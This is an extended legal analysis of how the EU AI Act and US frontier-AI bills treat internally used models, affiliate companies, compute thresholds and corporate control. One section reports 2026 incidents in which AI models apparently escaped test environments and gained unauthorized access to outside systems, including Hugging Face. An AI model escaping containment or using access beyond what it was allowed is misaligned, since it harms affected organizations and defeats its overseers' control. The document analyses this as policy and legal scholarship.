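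The objection to this step is that a recital can explain an article but can't change it. Pistillo cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital "may cast light" on how to interpret a rule. Yet elsewhere in the chapter, Pistillo relies on the limits of recitals to dismiss a different recital that would widen the research exemption. Opponents could apply the same case law to Recital 97, arguing that Article 2 makes putting into service a trigger for systems but not for models, and that a recital can't add the missing trigger. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that the drafters may have left the trigger for models out of the article because the recital made it unnecessary.

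The rest of Recital 97 complicates things further. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, three sentences follow, and each pulls against the one before:

- The model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, so long as people's rights are not affected.
- General-purpose models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
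- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before their placing on the market.

The "purely internal processes" sentence is the closest the Act comes to an express internal-use exemption, and Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The word "always" seems to override that sentence for frontier models. But a company could argue that a model it uses only to research the next model isn't a general-purpose model in the legal sense, and so can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Article 3(63), which is binding, contains a similar exclusion that would support this argument.

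Pistillo would answer that the exclusion lasts only until placement, and that placement happens when the company puts the surrounding system into service. Both arguments are circular, because the company assumes that internal research comes before placement, while Pistillo assumes that it can amount to placement. The company's position is much weaker once staff also use the model to draft contracts or screen job applicants, since no one would still call it a research model.

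Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covers internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would reach a company's narrow internal tools and miss its most capable models. That would be odd, though perhaps intended. Pistillo acknowledges that other commentators see the model duties as a "light" version of the system duties.

### The Commission's guidelines and the Blue Guide

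One could argue more directly, without Recital 97, that "placing on the market" includes a company's own use. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law also counts use in the trader's own business. Pistillo argues from these that giving staff a model for business purposes could itself be placement. The main difficulty, which Pistillo concedes, is that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

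The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, add little to Recital 97 on whether a provider's own use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Their examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, are software libraries, cloud services, chatbots, mobile apps and use for internal processes. Pistillo quotes the last example as apparent confirmation that a provider's own use counts. But the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines limits that example to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

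The condition could still cover many unreleased models. If Lab's unreleased model writes most of the code for a chatbot that Lab sells in Europe, one could fairly argue that the internal work is essential to the product. Lab would argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves, only more slowly, and the FAQ doesn't specify whether "essential" means indispensable or just important. A lab that sells nothing would not meet this part of the condition, however powerful its model.

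Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, before a model is placed on the market, but that its guidelines contain no significant explanation.

Pistillo draws on both the guidelines and the Blue Guide for supply between companies in one group, but cites nothing from either. The Act's own definitions help a little. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "directly to the deployer", and Sister would be a deployer if it used the system under its own authority. The definition therefore appears to cover Lab handing a finished system to Sister for use in the Union, and nobody has to decide whether Sister is a third party, which is an advantage over the US texts.

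If Lab hands over the bare model, the position is less certain. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, as a general rule, when another company builds a developer's model into its own system, the developer remains responsible for the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution on the Union market. The rule as reported has no exception for a sister company. But Recital 97 refers to "third parties", so if Lab's model is essential only to a service that Lab provides to Sister, the question of who counts as a third party arises again.

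### How narrow are the research exemptions?

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems, and their output, from the Act if a company has "specifically developed" them and put them into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues from the words "specifically" and "sole" that a model the whole company uses for code, contracts and research doesn't qualify, because it has several purposes. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps any other system that may be used for research under the Act.

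That still leaves a model used only to build better models. Pistillo notes that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Applied to AI, this gives two tests, scale and purpose. Scientific research would include training small models to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior, and building a small model whose internal computations researchers can trace. Product-oriented research would include work on using a company's chips more efficiently, and on training methods that fix weaknesses in its current systems.

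There are many objections to this, and Pistillo raises most of them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is huge and plainly scientific. Purpose is also doubtful, because a new learning method found in pure research may become the basis of the next commercial model. The word "or" in "AI systems or AI models" leaves another opening, since a company might put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science and claim the exemption for the system.

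No court is bound to adopt either definition, and a chemicals rule about tonnes seems a weak basis for a rule about software. The textual argument from "sole" is much stronger. It is enough to defeat the exemption for any model in general use around the company, but not for a dedicated research model.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done on a model, not work done with it, so the exclusion ends when the company first puts the system to use. On the contrary reading, a model that never reaches a market is always "prior to" that market, so the exclusion would never end. Whether this reading succeeds depends on the earlier dispute over whether a company's own use counts as placing on the market or putting into service. Even on Pistillo's view,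 it is unclear whether the exclusion covers planning, initial training and later refinement, or only some of these stages.

The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", according to the text in ETO Agora. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on AI in healthcare, describes such testing as temporary tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, and criticizes the Act for never defining real-world conditions in general terms. A regulator might want to apply the exception to a test that accidentally extends outside the laboratory, but the definition fits poorly because it describes a planned trial.

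### What the Code of Practice asks, and when

Developers can show they meet the Act's duties for models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Code's wording on unreleased models is firmer than the Act's. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", and go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. The glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

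Kwon and Casper find that signatories must submit a Model Report, which contains their detailed risk analysis, when they place a model on the market. The report must describe how the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This information would be useful to a regulator when internal use begins, but the regulator doesn't receive it until release. Until then, the main document is the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its approach at a high level. The duty to report serious incidents, however, applies throughout the model's lifecycle.

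| What the Code asks | During development and internal use | At placement on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risk and proceed only if acceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and Security Framework | Yes, the main document | Yes |
| Detailed Model Report | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports | Yes | Yes |

Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, as Kwon and Casper note, so Lab's nightly updates would cause the same problem under the Act as in California.

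The phrase "entire lifecycle" can mislead, because it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases. Pistillo separates that question from when the duties begin. If the Act covers a model because the company releases it, the duties also apply to the period before release. A company may not know at the start of training whether it will release the model. Complying from the beginning is prudent, but a company that later decides against release could argue that it never had a legal duty to comply.

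### The 2026 enforcement dispute

These arguments have since come before a regulator. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

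The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2. By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent requests. In its first requests, the Commission asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

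Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the legal argument from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to call an agent "put into service" because it escaped during a test. An anonymous Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a lab. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

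The comparison has little support in the text, though it makes intuitive sense. Under Article 2, the Act's scope depends on where a company supplies or uses a system and where someone uses its output, not on where the harm occurs. The nearest provision covers output used in the Union, but it would be strange to say that the victim of a hack had "used" the output. Scannell's argument is stronger on this point.

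The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This is hard to reconcile with an official's promise not to enforce during testing. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report, required under the Act, on an earlier escape in May. If the Act required that report, it already applied to a model under test.

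Others whom Soares interviewed divide along similar lines:

- Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs and lacks resources and political backing. But when he lists the powers, he speaks of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the very condition in dispute.
- Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built on market concepts.
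- Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, would look instead at whether the companies kept their commitments under the Code. He doubts that market restrictions would do enough, because a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another.

The Commission could open formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision slips, according to a Bloomberg report cited on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for research. This theory differs from the one the official gave in October.

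This is a better theory, at least for a model that the company goes on to release. The Commission could argue that the developer of a covered model had to assess risks throughout the model's life and did not do so properly during testing. It would not have to show that the test itself fell under the Act. For a model that the company shelves, the theory works only if the company's own use is enough to bring the model under the Act.

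The cases might not settle how the Act treats ordinary internal use. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting testing before first internal use, so Pistillo and Scannell could agree about a model that had only been tested. They would disagree about a model that staff had already been using for their daily work. If staff at either company had used its model this way before the test began, the Commission would have a reason to argue the point. Otherwise, it could win both cases without a ruling on ordinary internal use.

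## Finding the gaps when one company trains a model and another uses it

For a finished system, the EU's AI Act doesn't seem to require deciding whether Sister is a third party. US drafters made that question unavoidable by writing duties for a "frontier developer" that either keeps a model or gives it to a "third party". A company in the same group fits neither case neatly. The earlier example of Parent, Lab and Sister shows the difficulty if we assume that the group earns billions of dollars a year, mostly from Sister's advertising.

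The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the word "affiliate" only where it defines the term and where it defines a large frontier developer, which adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Sister's revenue can therefore make Lab a large developer, but none of the act's duties mention affiliates. The act doesn't define "person" or "third party", and most of the gaps below come from those two terms.

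### Case 1: Lab gives its model to Sister

Lab trains a frontier model, does not offer it to anyone outside the group, and lets Sister use it throughout the advertising business. It makes no difference whether Lab sends the weights or lets Sister's staff log in, because "deploy" covers making a model available for use as well as for copying.

If Sister is a third party, Lab has deployed the model and owes a public transparency report by the time Sister gets access. Treating Sister as a third party is the plainer reading, because Lab and Sister are separate legal persons. The legislature wrote "together with its affiliates" where it wanted to look at a whole group, but used no similar wording in the definition of "deploy".

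If Sister is not a third party, the model is presumably still in internal use. Lab then owes no public report, but its framework and its summaries to the state should cover the advertising work. The act's use of "third party" for outside evaluators gives this reading some support. If Sister counted as a third party everywhere, Lab could have Sister test the model and then claim a third-party evaluation, which the legislature surely did not intend. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, suggests the opposite reading. It requires a "third party" auditor and separately bans any auditor that has a financial interest in the developer or in which the developer has a financial interest. The ban would be less necessary if "third party" already excluded related companies, though it would still matter for small shareholdings.

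There is also a reading on which the handover is neither deployment nor internal use. Lab's lawyer would argue it in two steps:

1. A third party is an outsider. Sister has the same owner as Lab, so it is no outsider, and Lab has deployed nothing.
2. The summaries cover a large frontier developer's "internal use of its frontier models". The developer is Lab alone, since the act counts Lab's revenue "together with" that of its affiliates and so treats them as someone else. Sister's advertising is therefore not Lab's internal use.

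Each step is defensible alone, but together they treat the whole group as one company when deciding who is a third party, and Lab as a separate company when deciding what is internal. Nothing in the act supports switching between the two. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, and its findings describe a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" from the most advanced systems. A court that takes this seriously could accept either of the first two results but should reject the third. Lab could fairly complain that it could not know which of two duties applied, but that is a better reason to excuse a past mistake than to leave the activity uncovered.

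Lab's argument is harder to dismiss if it hands the model over so that Sister's engineers can keep training it. The definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for "developing or evaluating the frontier model", so Lab has not deployed the model, even if Sister is plainly a third party. Since the engineers work for Sister, Lab can also say that this isn't its own internal use. Lab treats itself as a separate company throughout, so the objection about switching lines doesn't apply. The exclusion covers only work on the model itself, not using it to build a different one. But a drafter who merely declared that affiliates are third parties would leave this gap open.

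Some duties apply wherever the model runs. Lab must report critical safety incidents that concern "its frontier models", including one at Sister. However, the 15-day reporting period begins when Lab discovers the incident, and Sister, which is not a frontier developer, has no duty under the act to tell Lab anything. Deception is reportable only if the model deceives "the frontier developer", so if Sister runs the monitoring and the model deceives Sister, the definition doesn't literally apply. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same wording. California's new whistleblower protection also restricts only frontier developers, so a safety engineer at Sister who reports a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

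New York's final text, unlike California's, defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If Lab and Sister are working to a common plan, they are arguably one person and so one frontier developer, and Sister's use is that developer's internal use. This rules out the "neither" reading, but it also gives Lab a good argument that it owes no public report.

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in 2025, instead defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025 and its replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the first version, most models that reached Sister would already have counted as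 deployed, because Lab would have used them for its own work. But that version still bound only the developer, so if Lab had trained the model purely for Sister and never used it, the same argument about whose use it was could have arisen again.

### Case 2: Lab and Sister share the training

A lab trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. Its sister company takes the weights and trains them further with 0.4 × 10^26. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold of 10^26.

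SB 53 applies its computing-power threshold separately to the model and to the company. The model's total includes later training as well as the original run, so the finished model is a frontier model. A company meets the threshold only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Lab has used 0.8 × 10^26 and Sister 0.4 × 10^26, so neither has used enough. On the plain reading, the frontier model therefore has no frontier developer, and nobody owes any of the act's duties for it. Parent's billions don't change this, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large frontier developer.

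In theory, sister companies could train a model with any amount of compute this way without any of them counting as a frontier developer. For example, if five companies each added 0.9 × 10^26 operations in turn, the resulting model would have been trained with 4.5 × 10^26 operations.

*More on SB 53*, a critical essay written before the bill became law, reads the definition the same way, though its example is a pair of unrelated companies. It concludes that a company with over $500 million in revenue can stay outside the large-developer rules by licensing someone else's base model and customizing it. A reader's comment under the essay disputes this, asking why a company that fine-tunes a model wouldn't inherit the original training run if the counting rule includes it. The definition of a developer does refer to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the counting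 rule. On that view, Sister inherits Lab's 0.8 and reaches 1.2. The words "has used, or intends to use" would still have a purpose, because they cover a company that has begun a large training run but not finished it.

The essay's reading is probably the better one. If the computing power used to train a model counts toward the total of anyone who modifies it, a five-person firm that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer, even though the legislature found that it should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Sister is nothing like that firm, since it supplied a third of the computing power and belongs to a very rich group, but the text provides no way to treat the two differently.

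The Attorney General might have a stronger case against Parent. If Parent planned both runs, paid for the chips and gave the orders, the Attorney General could argue that Parent "initiated the training" and used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations through its subsidiaries. Or if Sister trained the model as Lab's contractor, following Lab's instructions, perhaps Lab used all of the operations. Both arguments depend on internal documents about who decided what, and courts are usually reluctant to treat separate companies as one.

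New York's definition of "person" covers a planned split, because Lab and Sister would be acting in concert and so count as one person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It doesn't cover an unplanned split, in which Lab shelves its model at 0.8 × 10^26 operations and Sister decides a year later to build on it. The act also doesn't define "acting in concert" or specify which member of the group must publish the framework and pay any penalty.

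The FRONTIER Act drops the words "the person has used". It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Sister finished a model that meets the threshold, so it looks more like a frontier developer under this Act than under California law, although a lawyer could still argue that the entity itself must have used that computing power.

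*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by Ball (2025), avoids the puzzle. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights is "a developer of that fine-tuned model", and the definition also covers those who set the objectives and direct the training, which could include Parent. The definition can be this broad because the draft's duty to publish a safety framework begins only at $1 billion of research spending, so it doesn't apply to the five-person firm.

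### Case 3: Lab sells the weights to a company that trained nothing

Suppose an unrelated company, Buyer, pays Lab for a frontier model and all the rights to it. The sale is a deployment, so Lab owes a transparency report. Buyer has not trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, whatever its revenue, and it owes nothing at the sale or afterward. It can run the model throughout its business with no framework, no internal-use summaries and no duty to report incidents.

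Lab might still have duties, since they concern "its frontier models", but the act leaves open whether a model that Lab trained and then sold is still Lab's. If it is, Lab must report incidents that it may never hear about, and if it isn't, nobody has to report them. If the buyer is Sister, and Sister doesn't count as a third party, even the report at the time of sale is no longer required.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, also worried that an original developer would be responsible for changes made to its model after the sale. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they asked for a clause to exclude models that "unaffiliated parties" had substantially modified. *More on SB 53* proposed a similar sentence, but the final act has no such exclusion. The worry seems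 overstated, since the duty to publish arises when a developer itself deploys a modified version. But the exclusion would have been useful because, by excusing developers only for changes by unaffiliated companies, it would have implied that changes by affiliates do count.

An earlier print of the New York State Legislature's bill addressed this case by providing that if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer. The clause was still in the bill when it went to the governor in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. A seller could easily have avoided it by keeping a license to use the model for its own research. The seller would then not have transferred full rights, so the buyer would not have become the large developer.

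The final law has no such clause. It does require a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. That may alert the state to the sale, but the duty to file still belongs to developers, and the listed contents don't include the buyer's name, though the responsible office can ask for more. A regulator could try to use one sentence on penalties against Buyer, since it refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. However, the act never defines a large frontier model, and the sentence covers only disclosures "as required by this section", which requires them only of large frontier developers.

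The same print would also have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had structured themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate recovery. This would have let the state collect a penalty from Parent, but it would not have made Sister or Buyer a developer. The final law's section on violations omits this provision too.

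### Case 4: Which labs count as large?

Now suppose Lab did all its own training and earns $20 million a year. As Parent's subsidiary, it is a large frontier developer in California and New York because the group's revenue is far above $500 million.

In a smaller group, the revenue total could be disputed. If Sister earns $300 million from advertisers and pays all of it to Lab for use of the model, the two companies "collectively" have gross revenues of $600 million by simple addition. Under consolidation, which treats the group as one company and cancels payments inside it, the total is $300 million. Neither state's law specifies a method.

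Suppose Lab has the same model and staff, but five investment funds each own a fifth of its shares. If no fund controls it, Lab has no affiliates and its revenue is $20 million. It is then no longer a large frontier developer, so it doesn't need a framework or internal-use summaries. It must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report on deployment, but it faces no civil penalty if it fails to, because the penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. None of these texts defines "control", so it is unclear whether a fund has it by holding a budget veto or getting first use of every new model.

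The FRONTIER Act adds a second condition. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. An independent lab that spent $2 billion and earned $10 million meets the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents or face fines, but it would not need a framework, annual audit, registration or internal-use summary.

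Few labs would fall into this gap, since $50 million over three years is not much. But a lab that uses its models only internally has nothing to sell, so the few labs in the gap are likely to be of this kind. The Under Secretary of Commerce could not close the gap by regulation, because the bill allows regulations to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

A rich parent should bring the $2 billion lab back within the bill's scope, but the bill's definition of "affiliate" may prevent that. The states' definition covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", while the bill's covers only an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, Parent is not an affiliate of a lab whose shares it holds directly, but would become one if it put a holding company in between. This is almost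 certainly a drafting error, and a court would look for a way around it.

The bill's sponsors have already changed its thresholds somewhat. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under that draft, the $2 billion lab would have had none of the duties.

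New York moved in the opposite direction. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in training compute costs, regardless of revenue, as Willkie (2025) explained. Hochul negotiated the change to $500 million in revenue to match California, according to the National Law Review. The old test cleverly valued computing power at published cloud prices. If a cloud company with a minority stake sold a lab $1.5 billion worth of computing for $300 million, the old test would have counted roughly the full value. The FRONTIER Act counts "amounts paid or incurred", so a discount from an investor that isn't an affiliate could keep a lab below the threshold.

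### The dispute over revenue thresholds

California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025, but the three trade groups still wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small entities can build influential and possibly dangerous models. They also quoted the expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which warns that thresholds based on a developer's general properties can miss such companies and cover established firms from other industries that are only exploring AI.

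*More on SB 53* develops the second point. The threshold applies to company-wide revenue, and about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The essay argues that the threshold discourages them from building their own frontier models. The 9,100 figure overstates the problem, since a bank has no duties unless it trains a frontier model, and the essay itself expects nearly all such companies to license one. The essay's stronger argument is that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean startup trained it.

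Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The essay, though critical, also sees a practical case for the exemption, because heavy compliance costs can protect incumbents from new competitors. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

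The critics have the better argument on internal use, because revenue measures what a company sells, and a company can build a very capable model without selling anything. Concern for startups is a weak reason to exempt a lab with $2 billion to spend. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the class of large developers covers "well-resourced" ones, which is the right target. That lab is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, so the department would have grounds to recommend a spending test.

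Ball uses only a spending test, set at $1 billion over 36 months. It counts affiliates, with control starting at 25 percent of the votes. The company has to decide which costs count as frontier research, and outsiders may find that harder to check than sales. An efficient lab of the kind the trade groups had in mind could also stay under the limit. The FRONTIER Act already measures both spending and revenue, so replacing "both" with "either" would cover the $2 billion lab. That change would also make every frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years a large developer, so the drafter might want to raise that figure.

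| Case | Plain reading | Contrary reading | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lab gives Sister a model to use (SB 53) | Sister is a third party, so Lab has deployed the model and owes a public report | The use is internal to the group; on the weakest reading, it is neither | Whether "third party" and "internal use" include affiliates |
| 1, variant. Sister keeps training the model (SB 53) | Not deployment, and not clearly Lab's internal use | Lab's internal use, because the group is one enterprise | A duty that covers development work by affiliates |
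| 2. Split training (SB 53) | A frontier model with no frontier developer | Sister inherits Lab's count, or Parent used the whole amount | Whose computing power counts toward a company's total |
| 2. Split training (New York) | With a common plan, the two companies are one person | Without a common plan, neither is a frontier developer | What "acting in concert" means, and who files |
| 3. Sale of weights to Buyer (SB 53, New York) | Lab reports at the sale; Buyer owes nothing | If Buyer trains the model further, it inherits the count | A duty on whoever acquires the weights |
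| 4. Low-revenue lab with a parent (SB 53, New York) | Large if the companies' combined revenue passes $500 million | Possibly not large, if payments inside the group cancel out | How to count payments between affiliates |
| 4. Same lab with minority investors (SB 53, New York) | Not large | Large, if one investor's rights amount to control and its revenue is high enough | A definition of control, and a spending test |
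| 4. $2 billion spent, $10 million earned (FRONTIER Act) | Not large if independent, nor, read literally, if Parent owns it directly | Large if a rich parent counts as an affiliate | "Either" for "both"; "directly or indirectly" |

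## Defining an affiliate by control, as securities law does

The AI laws in California and New York use only half of US securities law's definition of an affiliate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, uses the term for people and companies so close to a listed company that their dealings in its shares call for extra rules. The SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024) defines an affiliate in terms of control, and control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company or other person. Someone can have this power directly or indirectly, through votes, "by contract, or otherwise". The SEC's *17 CFR 230.405* (2016), which covers offerings of new shares, defines both terms in nearly the same words.

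In Counsel Stack's copy of its definitions, SB 53 repeats securities law's definition of "affiliate" in a slightly different order but omits the definition of "control". The New York State Legislature did the same. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also leaves "control" undefined and changes the definition of "affiliate".

| | SEC rules | SB 53 and New York | FRONTIER Act |
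|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be an affiliate | A person | A person | An "entity" |
| What links the two | Control, directly or through intermediaries | The same | Control "through an intermediary" |
| What control means | Power to direct management and policies, by votes, contract or otherwise | Not defined | Not defined |

Under the SEC's definition, the power to direct a company counts as control, whether or not anyone uses it. If Parent lets Lab's managers run the company as they like, Parent still controls Lab because it could replace them at any time. The SEC also chose not to put a number in the definition. Its rules do set percentages for other terms, such as "majority-owned subsidiary", in which the parent holds more than 50% of the votes.

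### What a court would do without a definition

If California's Attorney General argued that the investment fund with a fifth of Lab's shares controls Lab, the court would have to look outside SB 53 for the meaning of control. The SEC's definition is the obvious candidate, because American courts usually assume that legislators who borrow a technical term also borrow its settled meaning.

California's own company law supports the same reading. Section 160 of the Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct management and policies, although for a few listed purposes, including some mergers, control means more than 50% of the voting power. A company could cite that narrower test and argue that courts should read a statute with million-dollar penalties narrowly. The wider test should still prevail because it is the code's general rule and SB 53 directs courts to construe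 the act liberally.

Even if the law defined an affiliate by control, a court would still have to weigh the evidence. The Securities Law Blog describes deciding who is an affiliate as a "facts and circumstances" analysis, which means no single fact settles it.

### Votes, contracts and vetoes

Votes are the usual starting point for judging control. A holder with more than half of them can normally elect the board, and the board appoints the managers. Whether a holder with less than half can do so depends on who else holds shares and how many of them vote. If one investor has 40% of the votes and the holders of only half the remaining 60% vote in a typical election, that investor casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%.

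Under Delaware company law, a controlling shareholder owes duties to the other shareholders, so the state's courts have often had to decide whether a minority holder has control. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), the Court of Chancery found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with 21.9% of the votes, at least when the company negotiated his pay. The court relied on his position as chief executive and his close ties with the directors who were supposed to bargain over the award. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, but it did not decide whether the finding of control was right.

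The same trial court reached the opposite conclusion in *In re KKR Financial Holdings* (2014). A company owned by the investment firm KKR managed a finance business's daily operations under a contract, but KKR owned less than 1% of the business's shares. The court asked whether KKR could dictate the business's board vote on a merger, and found nothing in the complaint to suggest that it could.

KKR might well have lost under the SEC's wording, because running a business under a contract looks like directing its management "by contract". The two tests differ because they serve different purposes. Delaware's courts were asking whether the board could protect shareholders in one transaction, while an AI regulator would want to know who decides how a lab uses its models. A court that applied Delaware's meaning of control to SB 53 could miss a company that runs a lab's research under contract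 but owns almost none of the lab.

Delaware's legislature narrowed that meaning further in March 2025, amid worries that companies would move their legal home to other states. A shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the board now needs at least a third of the votes, plus managerial power, to count as controlling, so Musk's 21.9% would no longer be enough.

A veto is harder to fit into the SEC's definition, because its holder can stop a decision but can't make one. EU competition law is clearer about vetoes. The EU Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, and under the European Commission's guidance a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers is normally enough. A veto over winding up the company normally isn't enough, because it only protects the value of a minority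 investment. The fund with a fifth of Lab and a veto over its budget would therefore share control with Parent.

The same approach settles who controls the joint venture that runs Lab's models on chemistry. Lab and the drug company each own half, so each can block the other, and EU law treats them as having joint control. Under the SEC's definition, one could argue either that neither has the power to direct the venture or that they share that power.

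Joint control creates a new problem if a statute exempts transfers between affiliates. Lab could give its model to the joint venture, which is Lab's affiliate, and the joint venture could pass it to the drug company, which is the joint venture's affiliate. Both transfers would be exempt, even though the drug company has no relationship with Lab apart from the venture. A drafter can prevent this by exempting only transfers to affiliates of the original developer.

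Dependence is the weakest kind of evidence of control. The words "or otherwise" are wide enough to cover a supplier whose chips a lab needs to train its next model, but every large customer depends on some supplier, and the power to raise prices isn't the power to run the customer's business. Under the European Commission's sensible guidance, economic dependence can amount to control when a very important long-term supply contract is combined with a structural link, such as a shareholding.

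### Presumptions that make the answer quicker

Some laws reduce the uncertainty by presuming control at a certain share of the votes and letting the parties prove otherwise. The Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates investment funds, presumes that a holder of more than 25% of the votes controls a company and that a holder of 25% or less doesn't. The SEC can decide otherwise on the evidence.

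The Investment Company Act also has a much broader term, "affiliated person", which includes anyone who holds 5% or more of the votes. The term is mainly used to stop insiders from trading with a fund on terms that favor themselves. If an AI law used the 5% test to decide whose revenues count toward its size threshold, it would add together the revenues of companies that have no power over each other.

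The US arms-export rules, in FindLaw's *§ 22.120.40 Affiliate*, take a slightly different approach. They define control as the ability to direct a firm's general policies or day-to-day operations, and presume it when an owner has at least 25% of the votes and nobody else has as much or more. A 26% holder is therefore not presumed to control a company in which someone else has 60%. But the presumption also doesn't apply to a joint venture with two equal owners, where it would be most useful.

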